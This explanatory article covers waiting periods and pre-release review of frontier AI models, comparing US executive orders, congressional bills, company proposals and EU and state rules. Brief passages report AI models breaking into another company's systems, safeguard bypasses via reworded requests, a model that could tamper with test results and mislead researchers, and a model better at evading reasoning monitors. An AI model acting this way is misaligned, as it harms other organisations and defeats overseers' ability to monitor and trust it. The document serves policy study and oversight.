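# Waiting periods between regulatory acceptance and deployment of frontier AI models

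## What a waiting period after acceptance is

A waiting period after acceptance is a fixed number of days during which the law forbids a developer to release an AI model that the regulator has already found safe enough. Other institutions use this time to examine the model and the regulator's reasons for accepting it. They may criticise the decision but cannot reverse it. The wait adds oversight only if the examiners can learn something in that time that the regulator did not know, and if someone who can still change the release has to respond to it. Otherwise, it delays the developer and its customers with little benefit to the public. No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to contain exactly this rule, so the evidence comes from AI rules that partly resemble it and from comparable pauses in older industries, such as nuclear power and medicines.

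### The parties and their powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer sets out the grounds for releasing it in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker then decides whether to release the model. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

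Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case is good enough for release to go ahead. It is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, because some risk always remains. British safety regulation commonly requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this lets the party that owns a risk stop reducing it once the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Competent people can disagree about where that point lies.

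The waiting period, or standstill, begins at acceptance. While it lasts, an examining body, which is an institution other than the accepting regulator, may inspect the model and comment on it. Existing government bodies could fill this role, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models and was renamed CAISSI in 2026, and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The examining body has no veto, meaning no legal power to stop or reverse a release, but it can hope for a reopening, in which the regulator reconsiders its acceptance in light of new evidence.

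### An imaginary release

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to sell the public access to it. The statute and dates in this example are invented.

On 5 January the developer submits its safety case. Over the next eight weeks the regulator may ask questions, run its own tests, demand changes or refuse. The public may not use the model during this time. This is a review period, because the regulator has not yet decided whether to accept the safety case.

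On 1 March, day 0, the regulator accepts the safety case and publishes its decision. It sends two examining bodies the full file, including the safety case, the test results and its reasons. The developer must give both bodies access to the version of the model it plans to release. It may keep using the model internally and signing up customers, but it may not launch the service. If it changes the model during this period, it must ask whether the acceptance still covers the changed model. Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to state which changes would require a new one.

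For the next twenty days, the examiners read documents, run tests, and question staff at the company and the regulator. They may bring in outside specialists, but they have no authority to give orders.

On 21 March, day 20, the two examining bodies report their findings. One has found nothing significant, and the other has found that a reworded request gets past a safeguard on which the safety case relies. They send both reports to the regulator, the developer and the public, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Ten days remain in the waiting period. The developer may repair the safeguard, narrow the release, postpone it or do nothing. The regulator may reopen its acceptance and suspend it, or reply that it knew of the weakness and had allowed for it. The examiners can only argue their point.

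On 31 March, day 30, release becomes lawful unless the regulator has suspended or withdrawn its acceptance. Under the statute's default release rule, this applies even if an examining body has missed its deadline and has not finished its examination.

A legislature could keep the thirty-day waiting period and change nearly all the other rules. It could keep the reports secret, or require the regulator to answer them in writing. It could also give the regulator no power to reopen its decision. In that case, even if the examiners found a fatal flaw on day 20 and convinced the regulator of it on day 21, the developer could still lawfully release the model on day 31.

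### Four devices that resemble it

| Device | When examination takes place | May the developer release meanwhile? | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period after acceptance | After the regulator has said yes | No | The regulator, if the law lets it reopen |
| Review before a decision | Before the regulator has said anything | No, in the usual form | The regulator, by refusing |
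| Licence | Before the regulator grants it | No | The regulator, by refusing or revoking |
| Delayed effective date | No further examination | No | Nobody, short of a fresh decision |
| Monitoring after release | While the public uses the model | Release has already happened | Whoever has power to restrict or recall |

A waiting period is most easily confused with review before a decision, because both delay a developer's release by a set number of days. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify frontier models much as aviation regulators certify aircraft, recounts that a 1938 American statute gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that amendments in 1962 raised the limit to 180. The agency had that time to decide, and if it missed the deadline it could no longer deny the drug. A waiting period after acceptance starts once the regulator has decided,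 and gives time to someone else. A review can also end without a decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to American lawmakers that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, while the developer keeps the choice to release.

*Certified Safe* defines licensing, or "approval regulation", as a regime in which a firm may not market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments. Acceptance in the imaginary statute is a licence of this kind. The waiting period then delays deployment, as if the regulator had granted the licence with a start date a month later.

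To the developer, a waiting period looks identical to a delayed effective date, because both mean thirty days without sales. Legislatures often delay the start of a new rule so that people can prepare for it, and nobody re-examines the rule in the interval. A waiting period differs only in that an examining body has the file and access to the model, and produces a report. If that body had no staff, the waiting period would become a delayed effective date without any amendment to the statute.

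Monitoring after release provides much richer evidence, because millions of users try things that no tester thought of, but it begins only after people are exposed to the risk. For example, Anthropic (2026) proposes in its Advanced AI Framework that developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and harm that has already occurred.

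### What the regulator accepts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The objective, which is the top-level claim, is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

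No test can directly measure a probability that small, so the developer has to rely mostly on argument. The argument in the sketch is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument). The developer breaks this into smaller claims, each of which is that the model stays below a "red line" for a particular dangerous capability. The overall claim follows only if the developer has drawn every necessary line, put each in the right place, and measured the model correctly against all of them. The evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultations on where the lines should lie, a report from outside red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its faults) and a forecast of what later improvements might add.

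The scope is the stated setting, which includes the form of access, the safeguards in place and the assumptions about the future. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better software around the model, and for some further training. Beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Acceptance on these terms does not cover the same model with its weights free to download.

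A safety case can be neatly laid out and still be weak in several places. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the elements into types of claim, argument and evidence, but notes that classification alone does not show how to assemble them into a working case. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. They also object to the practice of building the case at the end of development. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of that record. An examiner who sees only the finished AI model and its test scores does not see the design decisions behind it.

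Inability arguments are also easier to support than the alternatives. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that models would eventually cross the red lines, and that developers would then have to argue that controls prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. At the time, there were no well-established methods for proving any of these claims. The more a case depends on them, the more its acceptance depends on the judgement of the people who approved it.

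### Why anyone would look twice

The regulator may have made a mistake. Safety engineers use "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what everyone already believes, and Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that errors and confirmation bias are a risk where the reviewing body is weak. A regulator that has spent eight weeks studying the developer's argument may find it hard to read it afresh. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one remedy. An outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims of its own. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic together, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims.

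Haste makes mistakes more likely. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that decision-makers work under growing time pressure, and that AI-written documents can look coherent even when no one understands what they describe. A good safety case may therefore no longer show that its writers understand the system, as it once did. These concerns support a second look, but they apply just as much to an examining body that has twenty days and produces its own AI-written report.

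Another worry is capture, in which a regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees. Reviewing safety cases takes subjective judgement, which leaves room for favours, and it can make the regulator depend on the industry for its knowledge of safety practice. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) adds that a credible evaluator must hire people who have worked at frontier laboratories, so a revolving door is close to unavoidable. A second institution helps against capture only if it is actually independent. With roughly five frontier developers in the country, two bodies could easily recruit from the same firms, use tests devised with those firms, and make the same mistakes.

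Sometimes the regulator lacks knowledge that another body has. An intelligence service may know which groups are trying to build a weapon, and a weapons laboratory may know which step is hardest. Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use this knowledge in model evaluations do not yet exist in usable form.

Finally, the facts can change after an honest and competent decision. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that a narrow potential bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds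 of millions of people. No regulator had formally accepted these models, so the episode did not test a waiting period, but it shows how much more disruptive a correction becomes once customers depend on the product. It is much less certain that examiners testing the model privately before release would have found the same bypass.

### For and against examination without a veto

Defenders of a waiting period argue that problems are easier to fix before release. A developer can then repair a safeguard with few people noticing. After release, it must interrupt its customers, and it cannot take back weights it has published. An examiner can press for a repair during the wait even without a veto. If the examiner reports a specific failure that others can reproduce, the regulator must either act or explain why it will not, and the developer knows that customers and courts may later read the report.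 Even if examiners find nothing, the regulator may justify its decision more carefully because it expects outsiders to go through its reasons within three weeks.

Withholding the veto keeps one institution answerable for the decision and spares companies a second gatekeeper with its own politics. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its own proposal, preferring several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper. Under that proposal, CAISI would not approve or block releases, but developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their response. The imaginary statute gives the defenders a stronger position than OpenAI's proposal does, because its regulator can suspend the release if the findings persuade it.

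Critics reply that if a warning binds nobody, the release on day 30 is the same as it would have been on day 0. Everyone who would have benefited from the model has waited a month, and the developer has lost a month's income. Khan writes of OpenAI's scheme that an evaluator without power to withhold permission is "not really a gate", and works in practice as a government red team with a disclosure requirement. She allows that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but they are weakest against catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit does not undo the event and disclosure does not prevent the release the evaluator warned against. Default release makes this worse, because the rule then binds least when the examiners are most overloaded. The public may also be reassured by a second examination that could not have changed anything.

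The critics can argue that a body should have the power to stop a release if its findings are grave enough to justify doing so, and that it could publish less serious findings afterward without delaying the release. Anthropic partly accepts the first point. One option it lists is an agency that could seek penalties or a ban on further releases when an independent evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or has had too little time or access to do its work properly.

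Defenders of the waiting period reply that the dilemma leaves out findings that neither the regulator nor the developer had reason to look for, but that would change the mind of one or the other if they arrived in time. For such findings, the examiner needs only a hearing before the release date. Both sides mostly guess at the empirical questions of how many such findings there are and how often a regulator is willing to reverse an acceptance it has just announced.

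## Review periods in AI rules and proposals

Since the spring of 2026, the White House, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed schemes for examining frontier models before public release. Several set a review period in days. Hardly any include a formal acceptance, so the review period nearly always comes before a decision or takes the place of one. The details that matter here are what starts the review period, how long it lasts, who examines the model, what the examiners may order, and what happens when the period ends.

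### Thirty voluntary days in the United States

No US federal statute requires developers to show the government a model before releasing it. The closest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are covered, so a model that raised concern only for its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

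The review period is counted back from the developer's planned release date. It can last at most 30 days, and a developer could offer only ten. The examiners cannot order the developer to do anything. The end of the period has no legal effect because the order never forbids release, so a developer could release the model before the period is over. The section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

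The order's wording puts the review earlier than press accounts usually do. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes it as 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "other trusted partners" as organisations such as critical infrastructure companies. The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and they would receive the model before the public did. A bank or a power company could then spend weeks using the model to find vulnerabilities in its own software, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage can last.

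The 30-day period came out of a negotiation. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that a May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days, while some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying the order could have been "a blocker". According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, the draft already disclaimed mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly still worried that a voluntary review could become compulsory. Twelve days after the cancelled signing, Trump signed a version with 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to reported lobbying.

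These accounts describe an argument about competition with China and the speed of release. None mentions anyone working out how long the tests would take. The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps if the review is too short to identify the risks, if major developers decline to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

The administration finished the framework in early August and presented it to the leading companies at the White House, but did not publish the text. CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same in mid-October. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that are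 state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close to launch as possible. A mixed group of officials conducts the review, with no single agency in charge.

During the 30 days, the model reportedly sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which most proposals do not. The framework also appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Examination before release is most useful for these models, because a developer cannot take the weights back.

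Secrecy also limits what the examination can achieve. The executive order does not require anyone to publish the examiners' findings, and outsiders who cannot read the framework cannot check whether a developer followed it. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could not examine a model during the same weeks as its American counterparts.

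Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers comply because they saw the government force two Anthropic models out of public use in June. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. On this view, a developer needs the government's approval, and the 30 days are only the amount of time the government has requested. The text of the order suggests that the arrangement is voluntary, and the critics' evidence consists of how officials treated a few models.

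CAISI already had voluntary agreements with AI developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and in May it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements gave the government access before and after release but did not provide for telling the public the results.

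### Bills that would make the review compulsory

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill comes closer to a true standstill than the executive order, because a developer could not lawfully release a covered model during the review. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA could extend a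 review only once.

Under the bill, the NSA would issue recommendations, and the developer generally could not release the model until it had carried them out. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that took four months to build, release would be delayed by four months. The word "recommendation" is therefore misleading, because the NSA would have something close to a veto. There is one large exception, which lets the developer release the model if the government fails to complete the review in time. The Food and Drug Administration worked under a similar default release rule after 1938.

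The review would apply again whenever a developer substantially modified a model. The burden would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, defined "substantially". A company that made such a change every six weeks would have a model under review for 30 of every 42 days. If the NSA used its extension each time, the next version would be ready before the agency had finished reviewing the previous one.

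Gottheimer defends the choice of examiner on the grounds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Representative Lori Trahan, a fellow Democrat, disagrees. Nolan quotes her as saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA knows more than any civilian office about how foreign governments break into networks, but it has little practice in publishing its reasons, and the public cannot put pressure on a developer over a finding that stays classified.

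Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have their own bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, from Trahan's office, lists "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms. The plan is to license private verifiers to do work that the Gottheimer bill would give to an intelligence agency. Audits and reports alone create neither a regulatory acceptance nor a waiting period. If the law made release conditional on a verifier's approval, that approval could serve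 as an acceptance, and a waiting period could then follow.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets no fixed review period. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the Energy Department would have to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the developer's obligations under the bill, which include supplying detailed information on training and architecture. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The fine might need to exceed that minimum to outweigh the income from an unlawful launch, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day.

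*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Lawmakers unveiled it after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This power could make an examiner's warning effective without any waiting period, provided the government used it before serious harm occurred.

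None of these bills appears to have become law. MeriTalk reported in mid-November that the American AI Security Act had gone to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the executive order. The company proposes that Congress require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. The evaluation would cover the model's capabilities, its safeguards, and the risk that remains when the system is deployed as the developer intends. OpenAI wants the statute to include a deadline but doesn't suggest a number of days. It also wants Congress to set thresholds for when a later version needs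 a new evaluation, so that developers can release minor updates without one.

CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If it ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy without penalty. OpenAI gives two reasons for these limits. It does not want the process to discourage gradual deployment, in which a company releases a model in steps and learns from each, and it thinks a new institution should take on duties only as fast as it acquires the staff and equipment for them. The second reason is a good argument for starting small but a weaker one for letting models go unexamined when CAISI is short of staff, since a rush of powerful releases would produce both the greatest need for CAISI and the longest queue.

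A separate recommendation in the same document softens the default by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer allowed to launch because CAISI missed its deadline could therefore sell to the public but not to federal agencies. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to help CAISI finish its evaluation.

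Anthropic's framework, also from June, would instead give a developer six months from the law's enactment to engage at least one independent evaluator. The developer would also have to publish a report on the risks of all its models at least every six months. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. A significant new model would also need a system card, which describes its tests and risks. The framework sets no waiting period between any of these steps and a release, so a model could reach the public between two reviews.

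The framework makes up for this with stronger remedies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of a dangerous model, and describes this power as going beyond existing law and the proposals then before Congress. The framework presents the power as a set of options, under which an agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

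Several optional safeguards would limit the agency. It might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe was imminent. It might also be allowed to act only on a list of violations, not on its own view of the risk. The list includes a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or its independent evaluator. Like the examining body in the imaginary statute, the evaluator would then have no power over the release, but its published finding would give another institution legal grounds to act.

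The two companies disagree most sharply about what should happen when an examination is unfinished. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer may proceed if the government's examiner lacks time, which protects companies from a slow or understaffed office. Under Anthropic's list of violations, an independent evaluator's lack of time or access counts against the developer and can lead to a ban on further releases, so companies have a reason to give evaluators access early. Part of the difference comes from who does the examining, because a developer can hire a private evaluator sooner and pay it to work longer but has no control over CAISI's workload.

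Others in the industry have favoured an intermediary between companies and government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the makers of state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the order went no further. Such a body would be the accepting regulator in a waiting period if its members had to follow its decisions. If it could only publish its opinion, it would be an examining body that depended on the companies it examined.

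### Rules whose clocks start at release or later

Existing laws mainly require documentation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. No state office examines the report before launch, and outside readers may not see it until the model is released. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

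New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Under both laws, the developer's reporting deadline starts only after something has gone wrong, so it gives the state no time to study a model in advance. Neither law makes a developer wait for an official's answer.

Europe's rules set looser deadlines but give regulators stronger powers. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Companies may also sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a safety report on each such model by the time they place it on the market. They may deliver the full report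 up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim report and the AI Office accepts that they are acting in good faith.

A European regulator may therefore read the complete case for a model's safety three weeks after the public has started using it. A developer does not need the Commission to accept the report before releasing a model, but the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the American examiners described above would have that power over a model already on sale. In effect, the EU examines models and can veto them after release, when there is more evidence but correcting problems is more disruptive.

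China comes closer to requiring advance approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a provider needs clearance before it launches, but it can then launch without waiting for another body to conduct a review. No other country appears to impose a fixed wait after approving an AI model either.

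The voluntary pledges of autumn 2026 are also tied to calendar dates. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of the four delays a release. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the parties agreed in December that the companies would hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027. An auditor who found a serious fault would report to the company's own directors, who could postpone a launch.

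### The clocks side by side

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | How long it runs | Who examines | What they may order | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | The developer grants access before a planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | Federal agencies | Nothing | No legal effect |
| American AI Security Act | House bill | Review before release or after a substantial modification | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA | Recommendations that generally bind | Release allowed if the review is unfinished |
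| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | No clock | Until the developer complies | Energy Department | No release without compliance | No expiry |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Evaluation before public release | A deadline, with no number given | CAISI | Nothing | Release allowed |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Risk reports at least every six months, system cards for significant new models | No fixed period | Independent evaluators | Nothing; an agency could seek fines, bans or restrictions | No expiry |
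| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Placing the model on the market | Full report up to 15 business days late | AI Office | Restriction or recall, under the AI Act | No hold on release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Deployment | Report due by deployment | No official before release | Nothing before release | No hold on release |

Suppose a developer has a model ready on March 1. In California, it can publish its report and launch that day. Under the executive order, it can also launch that day, or it can give the government the full 30 days and give trusted partners access on March 31. If Congress adopted OpenAI's blueprint with a 30-day limit, the public would have the model by March 31 regardless of CAISI's findings. Under the American AI Security Act, the launch date would be uncertain. If the NSA took its extension and still failed to finish, the developer could launch on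 April 30. If the NSA recommended a repair on April 30 and the repair took six weeks, the launch would move to mid-June.

The last two outcomes give both sides odd incentives. Because a developer can release its model if the NSA doesn't respond by the deadline, it might answer questions slowly in the hope that time runs out. An examiner who is running out of time has a reason to send a long list of precautionary recommendations on the final day, because the list would hold the model back, while admitting that the review was unfinished would allow its release. Congress could reduce the first problem by pausing the review period until the developer had handed over everything the NSA needed. The second is harder to solve, because a court would struggle to tell whether the examiner had been too cautious or had too little time.

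Default release does less damage in OpenAI's scheme because the public loses only a nonbinding report if CAISI misses its deadline. If the NSA misses its deadline, the government loses its power to require a repair. The stronger the examiner's powers, the more a default release rule resembles a gap in the law, and the more it matters whether the legislature has funded enough examiners.

### Which come closest to examination without a veto

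OpenAI's blueprint is the closest match to a waiting period between regulatory acceptance and deployment. The developer would hold a model back while CAISI, a public body, examined it, but CAISI could not stop the release, and the developer could launch when time ran out. However, no regulator would have accepted the safety case before CAISI began, so no official could reconsider that decision in response to CAISI's findings. Only the developer could act on a bad report, though having to publish its reply might put some pressure on it to do so.

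Like OpenAI's plan, Executive Order 14409 gives examiners no veto, but it does not require developers to wait. Its examiners work largely in private, which removes the public pressure that OpenAI's plan relies on. The American AI Security Act requires developers to wait but gives the examiner control over the release. The wait is therefore a review before a decision, with release allowed by default.

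Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's provides a way for evaluators' findings to prompt agency action. The evaluators cannot block a release, but the agency may be able to, much as a regulator might reopen its acceptance after an examiner's report. However, the framework has no standstill, so the agency might act only after the model was in use. A legislature that wanted the full mechanism could combine OpenAI's hold on release with Anthropic's provision for agency action, but it would also have to add a regulatory acceptance that the agency could reconsider.

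In the hypothetical statute, the regulator takes eight weeks to decide and the examiners then have 30 days, so the developer waits nearly three months between submitting its case and launching its model. The White House draft of May 2026 proposed a voluntary review period of up to 90 days, while some companies pushed for 14.

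## What the wait stops and what continues

A waiting period forbids only what the statute defines as deployment. In the hypothetical release, the developer cannot launch its public service for thirty days, but its engineers can still use the model at work, train a successor and keep the weights on the company's servers. Any of these activities could lead to serious harm before the public has used the model.

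### Where deployment begins

A legislature could borrow its definition of deployment from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license private verifiers. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available in commerce to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A wait using this definition would let an outside laboratory test the model but stop a bank from using it to look for flaws in the bank's software. The developer's employees are not a third party, so the wait would not limit how they use the model.

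Such a wait limits misuse by outsiders, to a degree that depends on how far the new model surpasses those already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, in November 2026. In one of the company's tests, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, succeeded in 31.5%. A 30-day wait would have kept that improvement from attackers for a month, but they could have kept trying to misuse the older model.

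### Use inside the company

Developers use their models extensively before release. Before OpenAI let more of its staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, it evaluated the model's behaviour and isolated its research environments more strictly. According to Infobae, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says that many employees use Sol, the lighter model, as their default, so they had presumably been using it for some time.

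OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the earlier model. OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, before any internal use. It then restricted the model for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. This was in effect a staged release to employees under conditions OpenAI set itself.

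According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model this good at hacking could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions of its own. OpenAI notes that the danger of unauthorised actions exists during internal development as well as after release. Delaying public release does almost nothing to reduce that danger. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no waiting period would have applied to it.

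Internal use can also do damage that appears only later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the GPT-6.2 system card on how a model that helps with research could corrupt it. The model might alter test code or results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Undetected errors could weaken the safety measures of future models and enter the next safety case, where an examiner would treat the altered results as evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to meet the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

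The US government's voluntary framework may restrict internal use, but the evidence for this is a single line in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan wrote that the line "seems to suggest" limits on the developer's staff, but the secure storage and access logs in the same report would make equal sense for government employees handling the developer's copy.

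If Nolan's reading is right, a developer that volunteers for review loses much of the use of its best model for up to a month. If the line refers to government staff, internal use continues as before. The second reading fits better with how readily the companies agreed to the framework, but the text needed to confirm either reading is unpublished. Outsiders also might not hear about an accident during this time. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

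The FRONTIER Act would regulate internal use through continuing duties. A large developer would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use, normally every three months. A licensed verifier would also have to assess those risks for the very largest developers. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, which could include losing control of a model that only employees had used. Continuing duties suit internal use better than a fixed wait because internal use often expands gradually and has no launch date from which to count thirty days.

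Internal use during the wait also has some value to the examiners. OpenAI says that using Astra internally helped shape the safeguards for customers, and it used more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to compare the model's behaviour with its predecessor's. A statute could require the developer to give examiners its monitoring records for the thirty days. These would show how the model behaved during a month of real work, which examiners could not reproduce in a short test.

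### Trusted partners and government

It is harder to decide whether the wait should stop access for partners, because early access can protect the public. CBS News reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations in April so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed to this as a step toward a public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

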